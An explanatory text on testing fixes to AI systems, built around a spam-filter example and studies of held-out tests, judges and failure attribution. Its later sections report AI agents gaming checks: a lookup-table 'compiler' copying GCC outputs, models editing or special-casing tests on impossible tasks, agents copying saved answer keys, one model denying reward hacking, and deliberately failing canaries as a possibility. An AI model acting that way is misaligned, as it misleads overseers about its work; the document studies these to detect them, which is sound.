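Researchers can match controls much more closely when they intervene inside a model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied multiple-choice questions that the model Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but got wrong after a rewording. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two wordings. Then, in one component of the model, they shifted the activity for the reworded question back along that difference. This repaired 13 of 27 failures. Shifts of the same size in random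 directions repaired none in 108 attempts, so the repairs did not come from merely disturbing the model by that amount.

Random shifts could not test whether the shift worked simply because it carried the letter of the correct answer. A good control shares the feature that might explain the result instead of the supposed cause, so the researchers also tried shifts from other questions with the same correct letter. These repaired failures in 10 of 148 attempts, compared with 16 of 37 for the question's own shift and 0 of 148 for random shifts. The answer letter may therefore explain a small part of the effect, but not most of it.

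That experiment also put the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. Someone who tested only one order might have concluded that a particular rewording confuses the model. Predicting that it would also cause failures in the other three orders, and then testing that prediction, would have shown that the conclusion was wrong.

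### Finding which part of a fix does the work

A fix often contains several changes, only one of which is needed. Fan and colleagues produced an unusually clear example because they planted the fault themselves. In a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix (a table of weights) with strong random noise. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

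The model first looked for the fault in the earliest layers, but edits there did not help in its tests. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix it examined with that matrix's median weight. In one matrix, in layer 30, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix had a ratio above 162. The model identified the layer 30 matrix as damaged, but its repair capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others.

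The researchers then applied each part of the repair separately and gave every version the same 200 mathematics problems.

| Version | Problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 117 |
| Damaged copy | 0 |
| Full repair (20 matrices) | 66 |
| Change to the named matrix only | 110 |
| Changes to the other 19 matrices only | 1 |

Changing the named matrix alone restored most of the lost ability, so the diagnosis was right. The last row also works as a reversal, because nearly all the failures come back when the other 19 changes are in place but the named matrix is still damaged. Those extra changes also did harm. With the full repair, the model solved 44 fewer problems than with the change to the named matrix alone, which nobody would have learned from the improvement from 0 to 66. It is worth removing the parts of a successful fix one at a time, because the result may get better.

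Ablation is harder to interpret when a failure has more than one cause. Suppose the spam filter misses a message both because the link is cut off and because the prompt tells the model to trust couriers. If either problem alone is enough to cause the miss, the filter will still miss the message after the length limit is raised, and a reviewer might wrongly reject truncation as a cause. With two suspected causes, the reviewer should test all four combinations: neither change, each change alone, and both together.

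### When the answer key is at fault

All of these tests assume that the failure is real. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case where it wasn't. In a production system, an optimiser rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts. A program turned human reviewers' feedback into correct-answer labels by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

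One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. The AI agent under test correctly flagged the omission. The judge model followed the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the agent's correct behaviour as an error to fix and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. This change made the agent agree with the labels more often but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

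A causal test would not have stopped this edit. Removing the tax rules made the "failure" disappear, and restoring them would presumably have brought it back, because the rules did cause the agent to flag the agreement. The mistake was counting the flag as an error, and somebody could have found that mistake by reading the agreement or the reviewer's original comment.

The label could therefore be the cause, and so could any other part of the system between the user's input and the score. Wahi also mentions a scoring script that crashed on correct answers because they arrived as a list. For the spam filter, the reviewer can check the main possible causes before anyone edits the prompt.

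| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Input pipeline | Print the exact text that the model received and compare it with the original message |
| Answer parser | Read the model's raw answers for some of the failures |
| Scorer | Score a few answers by hand and compare the results |
| Label | Ask somebody to relabel a sample without seeing the old labels or the model's answers |

The first check would have revealed the 500-character limit immediately. The sample for relabelling should include messages that passed as well as messages that failed, because a wrong label can also make a wrong answer look right.

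### How well models find the cause of a failure

Reading a long record of an agent's actions is slow, so developers increasingly ask a language model which step went wrong. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models at the time identified the faulty step in less than 10% of cases on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents.

The questions caused part of the problem. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and reminded the model of the rules the human annotators had followed, GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the benchmark rose from 6% to 24%. They then reviewed 29 cases and found the official answer uncertain in 14. In some of these, the run contained several separate attempts, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 matched the official answer 53% of the time on the 15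 clear cases but only 7% on the uncertain ones.

Longer records are still difficult to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the earliest decisive mistake, typically 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step 13.2% of the time, and the researchers' own method found it 24.1% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but at these rates a diagnosis needs to be tested before a fix is based on it.

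Some scores also overstate how well a method identifies the cause of a failure. On one part of Who&When, published accuracies range from 12.5% to 51.6%, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that always blaming the first step would score 15.9%. The paper also found that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, another agent benchmark, had a decisive step that replay could verify. This share varies between agents and benchmarks, but where it is low, looking for a single step that caused the failure often makes little sense.

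In *DoVer*, a model reads the log, proposes a faulty step and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. To test this diagnosis, the system restores the run to that step, applies the correction and continues from there, repeating the process for a total of three runs. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but still make little progress.

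Across three sets of tasks, this procedure validated 15% to 35% of the diagnoses and refuted 14% to 24%. In one refuted case, the model had blamed an agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. Between 29% and 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the correction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. When the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, *DoVer* could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

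The two-out-of-three rule doesn't account for runs that would have recovered anyway. If a run succeeds unaided 47.5% of the time, as in the four ARC-AGI-3 cases, a useless correction would pass the rule 46% of the time. This shows why unedited reruns are needed, but it is not an estimate of *DoVer*'s error rate, because those cases involved different agents and tasks. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a looser rule, which counts a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. With an unaided success rate of 30%, trying three useless replacements would wrongly identify a step as a cause 66% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts, so its result doesn't depend on one lucky run. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it has been validated only on two synthetic examples.

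Testing a diagnosis may also improve it. *REFLECT* (2026) replays a run with a patch for the suspected error and uses a change from failure to success as evidence in its final diagnosis. On all four benchmarks in its evaluation, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model.

Reruns are not always possible, for example when an agent has sent real emails. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model to assess hypothetical repairs without running them, starting from users' complaints where there are any. On the two parts of Who&When, this improved accuracy by 37% and 14% relative to the best earlier method. This makes it useful for choosing what to test, but the model's assessment that a repair would work is still a prediction.

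### Shortcuts and explanation tools

Researchers knew that models could give right answers for the wrong reasons long before there were language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The rule "messages that break off are spam" is an example.

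Explanation tools show what influenced a model's answer, so they seemed a natural way to find shortcuts. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its answers to 27 students, first without explanations and then with the influential parts of each image highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

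In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on planted shortcuts, then tested whether three types of explanation could reveal them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some also indicated that a model depended on a shortcut when it did not.

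Methods for diagnosing agent failures can also do well on a test without finding the real cause. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark that mixes natural failures with errors inserted by researchers. A simple classifier that judged each turn without seeing the rest of the run tied with GPT-4.1 overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but a method that does well on inserted errors still needs testing on natural ones.

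An explanation tool is most useful for suggesting what to change next. If it highlights the snow, the reviewer can put a husky on snow and a wolf on grass and see whether the model's answers change.

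## Scoring the fix on tests it could not have been fitted to

The editor of the spam filter's prompt could read all 1,000 test messages while rewriting it, so some of the rise from 820 to 850 may come from fitting the prompt to those particular messages. To find out how much, a colleague collects another 1,000 messages from the same weeks and labels them without showing them to the editor. The old prompt labels 815 of the fresh messages correctly and the new one 817. (These numbers are invented, like all the filter's others.)

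| | Visible messages | Fresh messages | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 82.0% | 81.5% | 0.5 points |
| New prompt | 85.0% | 81.7% | 3.3 points |
| Change | +3.0 points | +0.2 points | +2.8 points |

### How much of the gap could be chance

Another thousand messages would have given slightly different scores. The standard error of the gap between two separate sets of messages is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

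where p₁ and p₂ are the shares correct on the visible and fresh sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the sets. For the new prompt this is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + 0.817 × 0.183/1,000) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points, and it comes to 1.7 points for the old prompt too. The old prompt's gap of 0.5 points is well within that error. The new prompt's gap of 3.3 points is about twice the error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

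The reviewer also scores the old prompt on the fresh messages, because they might just be harder than the visible ones. If the old prompt had got 790 of them right and the new one 820, both gaps would be 3.0 points, and the fix would have helped as much on the fresh messages as on the visible ones. The relevant number is therefore the change in the gap, which here is 2.8 points.

That change has its own standard error. Both prompts labelled the same messages, so only the messages they labelled differently affect the gain. If the new prompt corrects b of the old prompt's labels and gets c wrong that the old prompt got right, the gain is b − c, with a standard error of about √(b + c). On the visible messages, the new prompt caught 60 more pieces of spam and blocked 30 more real messages, a gain of 30 with a standard error of about 9.5. Suppose that on the fresh messages it corrected 46 labels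 and got 44 newly wrong, a gain of 2 with the same standard error. The standard error of the change is then √(90 + 90) ≈ 13.4 messages, or 1.3 points. Treating the four scores as unrelated would have given 2.4 points, nearly as large as the change itself.

The gain on fresh mail is probably between −1.7 and +2.1 points (two standard errors either way). The reviewer can rule out an improvement of three points but can't tell whether the fix adds one point or nothing. Testing 4,000 fresh messages would halve this margin of error. So far, the prompt has changed 90 answers in every thousand for a net gain of two correct answers, which is a poor case for releasing it.

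### Which kind of test to use

Held-out tests suit most fixes, but two other designs catch problems that held-out tests miss.

| Design | What the reviewer compares | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Scores on visible and unseen tests of the same requirements | Almost any fix, if there are enough new labelled cases |
| Paired scorers | Two grades for the same output, one from a scorer that is easy to game and one from a more robust scorer | Free text or speed measurements, where the robust scorer is too slow or costly for everyday use |
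| Impossible tests | How often the system passes tests that no honest solution can pass | Suspected leaks of the answers, or an AI assistant whose honesty is in doubt |

### SpecBench

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence of how large a score gap can get. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, each requiring a whole program to be written from a written specification. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel.

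While working, the agent could run a set of visible tests, 59 per task on average, each of which exercised one feature. For a database, separate tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combined the same features, for example in a single query that joined, grouped and filtered. Every task had a reference program that passed both sets, and the researchers designed the held-out tests to add no requirement that the specification lacked. For a finished program c, they calculated

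Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of held-out tests passed. This is the same score gap as in the spam example.

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two under all three search strategies for choosing which draft to develop next. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend is a poor guide to any single project.

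Giving the agents more steps did not remove the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. In one run, the agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search strategy kept it because its visible score was higher.

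### Does a gap mean gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. The lookup table fits that description, but inability would explain much of their other evidence just as well. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their scores on the visible tests were nearly the same. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so a weak programmer who never cheats would produce the same pattern.

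When the researchers read some of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common failure was a database whose code for joining didn't share information with its code for grouping. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say the agent was not deliberately hacking.

The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, for a different project and against a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. They count this as reward hacking against the suite it was built for. But nobody had fitted the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, so on this task a gap of that size can come from a difference between the two sets of tests. (About half of the held-out tests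 came from the suite that the compiler's developers had used, so the gap would probably be larger without them.) Agents using one of the search strategies had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, and the rest of that gap could come from fitting to the visible tests or from inability to do the task.

A gap can also come from unfair tests. In ProgramBench, agents recreate a program by reading limited documentation and running the original, and their version is then scored on hidden, generated tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that nobody can pass this benchmark. A reference program that passes every test shows that the tests are consistent with each other, but not that someone could have worked out what they require from the specification.

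Several further checks help to separate gaming from inability.

- **Add visible tests of the missing kind, different from the held-out ones.** When Zhao and colleagues let agents see some tests of combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents had been able to do the work but had no test telling them to. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, which suggests that combining the features was hard in itself.
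- **Close the loophole and run the task again.** *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, includes whether the behaviour persists after this in its list of what a defensible report states. For the lookup table, that would mean removing GCC from the machine. If Codex then submitted a real compiler, it had been able to write one all along.
- **Run the task without any visible tests.** If the held-out score rises, the visible tests had drawn the agent away from the real task. If it stays low, inability is more likely.
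- **Read what the agent did.** *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands themselves show the purpose, and people checked each finding by hand. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) keeps confirmed violations apart from passes that the agent had not earned but where evidence of deliberate exploitation was insufficient.

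Reading may also detect cheating better than held-out tests do. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, EvilGenie, in which judge models outperformed those tests. The cause of the gap hardly affects the decision on the spam filter, because the new prompt isn't much better on fresh mail either way, but it does affect what to try next. If the editor fitted the prompt to the visible messages, hiding more of them may be enough, but if the model can't recognise the spam, the team needs a better model or more information about each message.

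### Two scorers for the same output

Fresh test cases don't help when the weakness is in the scorer. In the production system described earlier, one prompt raised its score by copying vocabulary that the judge model favoured. Such a prompt would probably do about as well on fresh cases, because the same judge would grade them. To catch this, the reviewer needs a second scorer that is harder to game.

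*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to run such tests while training a model against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Every 20 training steps, the researchers had the model answer a separate set of questions. The judge used for training graded each answer, and so did a stronger judge from another model family. Among other figures, the researchers tracked the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected.

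Judges differ in strictness, so the warning sign is a growing gap between their scores. A constant bias, like the scoring bug described earlier, can't make one score rise while the other falls.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress was real. Whenever the judge used in training credited a criterion it had not credited before, the researchers checked whether a majority of a panel of reference judges agreed. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

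The second scorer does not have to be a model. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel installed. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but the model did not train faster. Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad, because doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 1% of the running time is honest work even though it saves only 0.5% of the total. Still, the training speed of the whole model is always the right measurement for the person paying for the training.

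The second scorer can also be the original one, with passes obtained by cheating no longer counted. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) did this for models attempting hacking challenges, which lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges but solved only 2 of them honestly.

A robust scorer is usually slow or expensive, so the reviewer can apply it to a random sample of outputs from the old and new versions. The scorer should be a person or a model from a different family than the original judge, because similar judges may share a weakness. Its grades must not guide the editing. If an editor starts using them to choose prompts, the fix is being fitted to that scorer too, and the reviewer needs another one.

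### Tests that no honest solution can pass

An honest but weak system fails an impossible test, so inability can't explain a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tests from two existing coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. A "one-off" change alters one expected answer, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original requirement and adds one that contradicts it. The written task stays the same. The prompt instructs the model not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. The cheating rate is the share of these tasks that the model passes.

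GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Some models edited the tests. In one solution, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any string, so one value could equal two different strings. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how often the test had called a function, so that the function could return a different answer the second time.

Other researchers reran the benchmark in 2026. *ALEval* gave six newer models 103 conflicting tasks from LiveCodeBench, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used 348 from SWE-bench.

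| Source | Conflicting tasks from | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% |
| *ALEval* | LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%, GPT-5.4 81%, GLM 5.1 76%, Grok 4.20 5%, Claude Opus 4.6 4%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 2% |
| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.8 29% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was contradictory. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The agent's memory matters too. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 take notes while repairing tests that really were out of date. With those notes loaded, its cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, although nobody had asked it to cheat. Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed.

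Newer models don't reliably cheat more or less than older ones. On another coding benchmark, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* found confirmed violations in 24% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% with Claude Fable 5. The rate then fell sharply with Fable 5.1. A published rate for one model and prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another. To find out whether an assistant will cheat, a reviewer should slip a few impossible tasks into its ordinary work, with the usual model, instructions and notes.

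A pass proves that the code violates the written task, but not that the model meant to deceive anyone. In *ALEval*, researchers asked each model right after a pass whether it had reward hacked. Five of the six models admitted it at least 98% of the time, and the researchers suspect the models were simply confused about what the task required. Grok denied it in 3 of its 5 passes. Giving models an honest alternative helps. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

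Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, though they could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

Impossible tests need checking as well. *ImpossibleBench* ran the original correct patch and an empty patch against each altered SWE-bench test and discarded any test that either patch passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. Some faulty tests remained, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out another 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. Some would not compile, for example. If a model repairs such a file and then passes, the benchmark may record a sensible repair as cheating.

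### Canary cases

A single impossible test in an ordinary test set can reveal that agents are copying answers. Wahi discovered this by accident. One of the 47 cases in a contract-review test set had a faulty answer key, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, yet some agents scored 47 out of 47. They had found saved results from earlier runs on the same machine and copied the expected answers. With those files and the agents' tools removed, the score was 68.1%. On six test sets, agents that read the files scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

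Wahi now plants such "canary" cases, and a perfect score triggers a search for leaks before anyone accepts the result. A canary can reveal a leak through a route nobody thought of. It does not detect ordinary overfitting, and an agent could avoid triggering the search by failing the canary on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

One canary isn't enough for the spam filter, because there are only two possible answers and a filter with no access to the test labels will sometimes match a wrong one by chance. The reviewer could add ten ordinary messages with deliberately wrong labels and leave them out of the score. Suppose a filter without access to the labels misclassifies such messages 5% of the time, independently of one another. It would match five or more of the ten wrong labels less than once in 10,000 tries. If the filter matches eight with the new prompt, the labels have almost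 certainly leaked into that prompt. An assistant that pastes failing test cases into the prompt is especially likely to copy these messages, because the filter fails nearly all of them with the old prompt.

The instructions should ask the editor to report suspected label errors, so the editor doesn't have to guess how to handle them. An automatic optimiser is riskier because it may match the canaries' labels by making the filter mark ordinary mail as spam. Excluding the canaries from the score it optimises removes that incentive.

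### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set is only useful while its results have no influence on the fix. Even a score alone can reveal the correct labels. Someone could submit the filter's labels for the 1,000 fresh messages, receive the number correct, then change one label and submit again. The score goes up if the new label is right and down if the old one was. After a thousand such changes, they would know every correct label without reading a message. People don't usually do this deliberately, but anyone who keeps whichever prompt scores best on the fresh messages is using the same information more slowly.

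Tom Silver calls this "prompt fiddling" and demonstrates it in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026). Silver reworded a prompt for a planning problem until GPT-4.1 solved 8 of 10 tasks, then reworded it again until the model solved only 3. The higher-scoring prompt asks the model to narrate the plan as a story, and the lower-scoring one asks it to plan step by step. Silver doubts that a reviewer could tell how much fiddling lay behind either prompt. Some of the difference is probably luck, because there were only ten tasks and the wordings were picked for their scores, but a reader of the final prompt can't tell how much.

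*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for using a held-out set repeatedly while still being able to trust it. The analyst can access the held-out data only through this algorithm. For each question, Thresholdout compares the result on the visible data with the result on the held-out data. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the visible result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't learn its exact value.

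With a threshold of 2 points, an editor who asked about the old spam prompt would usually get back 82.0%, the score on the visible messages, because the gap is only 0.5 points. For the new prompt, the gap is 3.3 points, so the answer would be roughly 81.7% and would use up one unit of the budget. Overfitted changes therefore use up the held-out set much faster than honest improvements do. Even so, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. That growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how many looks a thousand messages can support.

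Wahi's system is simpler. It splits the cases once, keeps that split for the whole run, and after each change reads only the overall held-out pass rate, never the individual failures. It warns if the visible score rises and the held-out score does not. That rule would miss the problem with the spam prompt, because the held-out score rose slightly, from 815 to 817. The check has to compare the size of the two gains, not only their direction.

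Small held-out sets are a bigger problem. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. The largest had 19 cases. One round of optimisation raised the score on that set by 10.5 points, or two cases, and the visible score by 11.1 points. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but rerunning an unchanged test often moved the result by one case.

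For the spam filter, a workable set of rules would be:

1. **Keep three sets.** The editor reads the first set freely and compares prompts on the second. The third stays locked until there is one prompt to judge.
2. **Split by source.** Spammers send the same text to many people, so copies of one message can end up in every set and hide the gap. All messages from one campaign should go into the same set.
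3. **Give the key to someone else.** A person who isn't editing the prompt runs the locked test and reports only a rounded score or a pass or fail.
4. **Fix the number of looks in advance and log each one.** The log should include the prompts that failed, because a result from the first attempt means more than the same result from the fifteenth.
5. **Retire a set once anyone has used its failures.** Reading the failed messages is often the best way to improve the filter, and the team shouldn't forbid it. But those messages then belong with the visible ones.
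6. **Collect replacements continuously.** Labelling 250 new messages a month gives a fresh set of 1,000 every four months. The reviewer scores the old prompt on each new set as well, since spam changes and the new messages may be harder.

If no fresh messages are available yet, the reviewer can still test whether the gain depends on a lucky wording. Silver passes on a suggestion from a colleague, Nishanth Kumar, to paraphrase the prompt with a language model and report the paraphrase's score beside the original's. If five paraphrases of the new prompt score around 822 on the visible messages, most of the rise to 850 came from the exact words. If they all score about 850, the gain doesn't depend on the wording, but the prompt may still contain rules or examples that fit only those messages, so a test on fresh messages is still needed.

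## Testing inputs similar to the ones that were fixed

A thousand fresh messages can show how well the spam filter handles ordinary mail, but few of them will resemble the message that prompted the fix. Suppose the old filter missed this scam: "You have won a €500 voucher. Pay the €2 release fee today to claim it." The editor adds it to the prompt as an example of spam. The fresh messages might include one other scam of this kind and no genuine prize notices. For the fourth check, the reviewer therefore writes messages of both kinds.

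### Too narrow or too broad

A fix should carry over to inputs that share the cause of the original failure, and it should leave alone inputs that only look similar. For the voucher scam, the reviewer needs at least two messages:

- **A reworded scam:** "Your gift card is waiting. Settle the small handling charge before midnight and we will send it."
- **A real prize notice:** "You have won a €500 voucher in the staff raffle. Collect it from reception."

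| Reworded scam | Real prize notice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | Delivered | The fix works on messages of this kind |
| Caught | Blocked | The model now treats any prize as spam |
| Missed | Delivered | The model recognises only the original wording |
| Missed | Blocked | The model reacts to "You have won", which the real notice shares with the original scam |

The result from one pair can be misleading, so the reviewer writes a pair for each of 20 scams that the old filter missed and runs both prompts on all 40 messages. The results below are invented.

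| | Reworded scams caught | Real notices delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| New prompt | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The new prompt has the higher total, 29 to 24, but the total doesn't show that it loses six more real notices. How much those losses matter depends on how often such notices arrive compared with scams. If the company receives ten voucher scams for every real prize notice, the new prompt catches 5.5 more scams and loses 0.3 more notices for each real notice received. If scams and notices are equally common, and losing a real message is three times as bad as letting spam through, the harm (3 × 0.3 = 0.9) outweighs the gain (0.55). The reviewer can estimate the ratio of scams to notices from the logs. In either case, the editor should first try to rewrite the prompt so that it catches the scams without blocking the notices.

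### Ways to make similar inputs

| Method | Example for the spam filter | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The voucher scam in other words | Spam |
| Minimal change that flips the answer | The voucher scam, with "Pay the €2 release fee today to claim it" replaced by "Collect it from reception" | Not spam |
| Rule relating two outputs | Any message, with and without "Sent from my phone" at the end | The same label for both |
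| Edge case from the description of the change | The editor describes the change as "block prize messages that ask for a fee", so the reviewer tries a genuine conference invitation with an entry fee and a prize draw | Not spam |
| Search for differences | Any message that the old and new prompts label differently | A person decides |

A language model can write paraphrases quickly, but it may drop the detail that makes the message a scam, so someone should label each paraphrase without seeing the filter's answer. The reviewer also learns much less from twenty paraphrases of one scam, which all test the same trick, than from paraphrases of twenty scams.

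A contrast set is a group of inputs that differ only by small edits that change the correct answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, built 30 such pairs from mechanics problems. In one, a heavily loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, so its left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this lift. The other version changes only the gauge reading, to 2.84 mm *downward*, which is impossible. Two independent methods of calculation had to agree on each answer. Calculation can't prove whether a message is spam, so the reviewer should ask two people to label each pair and discard any pair on which they disagree.

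A rule relating two outputs is useful when nobody has labelled the inputs. Testers call this metamorphic testing. Let f(x) be the filter's label for message x, and let t be a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding "Sent from my phone". The rule is

f(t(x)) = f(x).

The reviewer can add the line to 10,000 unlabelled messages, because if a message's label differs with and without the line, one of the two labels must be wrong. Some labels will also change by chance, so the reviewer reruns the unaltered messages for comparison. If 90 labels change on a plain rerun and 240 change with the added line, the line probably accounts for about 150 of the changes. A rule can also limit the direction of a change. For example, adding a demand for a fee to a prize notice should never make the filter less likely to call it spam. These rules can't replace labelled tests, because a filter that labels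 everything "not spam" satisfies both.

Several of these methods were already part of CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues. It uses three types of test: simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes to the input that should shift the output in a known direction.

### Taking an edge case from the release note

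In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much one well-chosen edge case adds to a check. They wrote 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database SQLite. In each task, a program that worked on an old version of the software has to do the same job on a new one. Seven were controls that the upgrade did not affect. Many of the changes produce no error message. For example, one makes Python's function for adding up numbers return a slightly more accurate total, which no longer matches the totals already stored in a company's ledger.

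In the main experiments, a repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and use hidden inputs to find the wrong ones. They then counted how many wrong repairs would pass a release check that used only visible inputs. Typical inputs exercise the program in the usual way, and edge inputs exercise the behaviour that the release note describes as changed. The researchers got the correct output for each added input by running the old program on the old software.

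| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs let through |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs and one edge input by the researchers | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs and one input by a blind writer | 13.0% |
| Typical inputs and up to three inputs by a blind writer | 7.0% |

These are averages over the 52 affected tasks reserved for the final test. The check wrongly rejected 1.0% of correct repairs in every row, so the extra inputs did not increase wrongful rejections in this experiment. The researchers had seen the effect in an earlier study, and they repeated the test on 15 changes added since then. One edge input reduced the share of wrong repairs let through from 47.1% to 6.1% on those changes.

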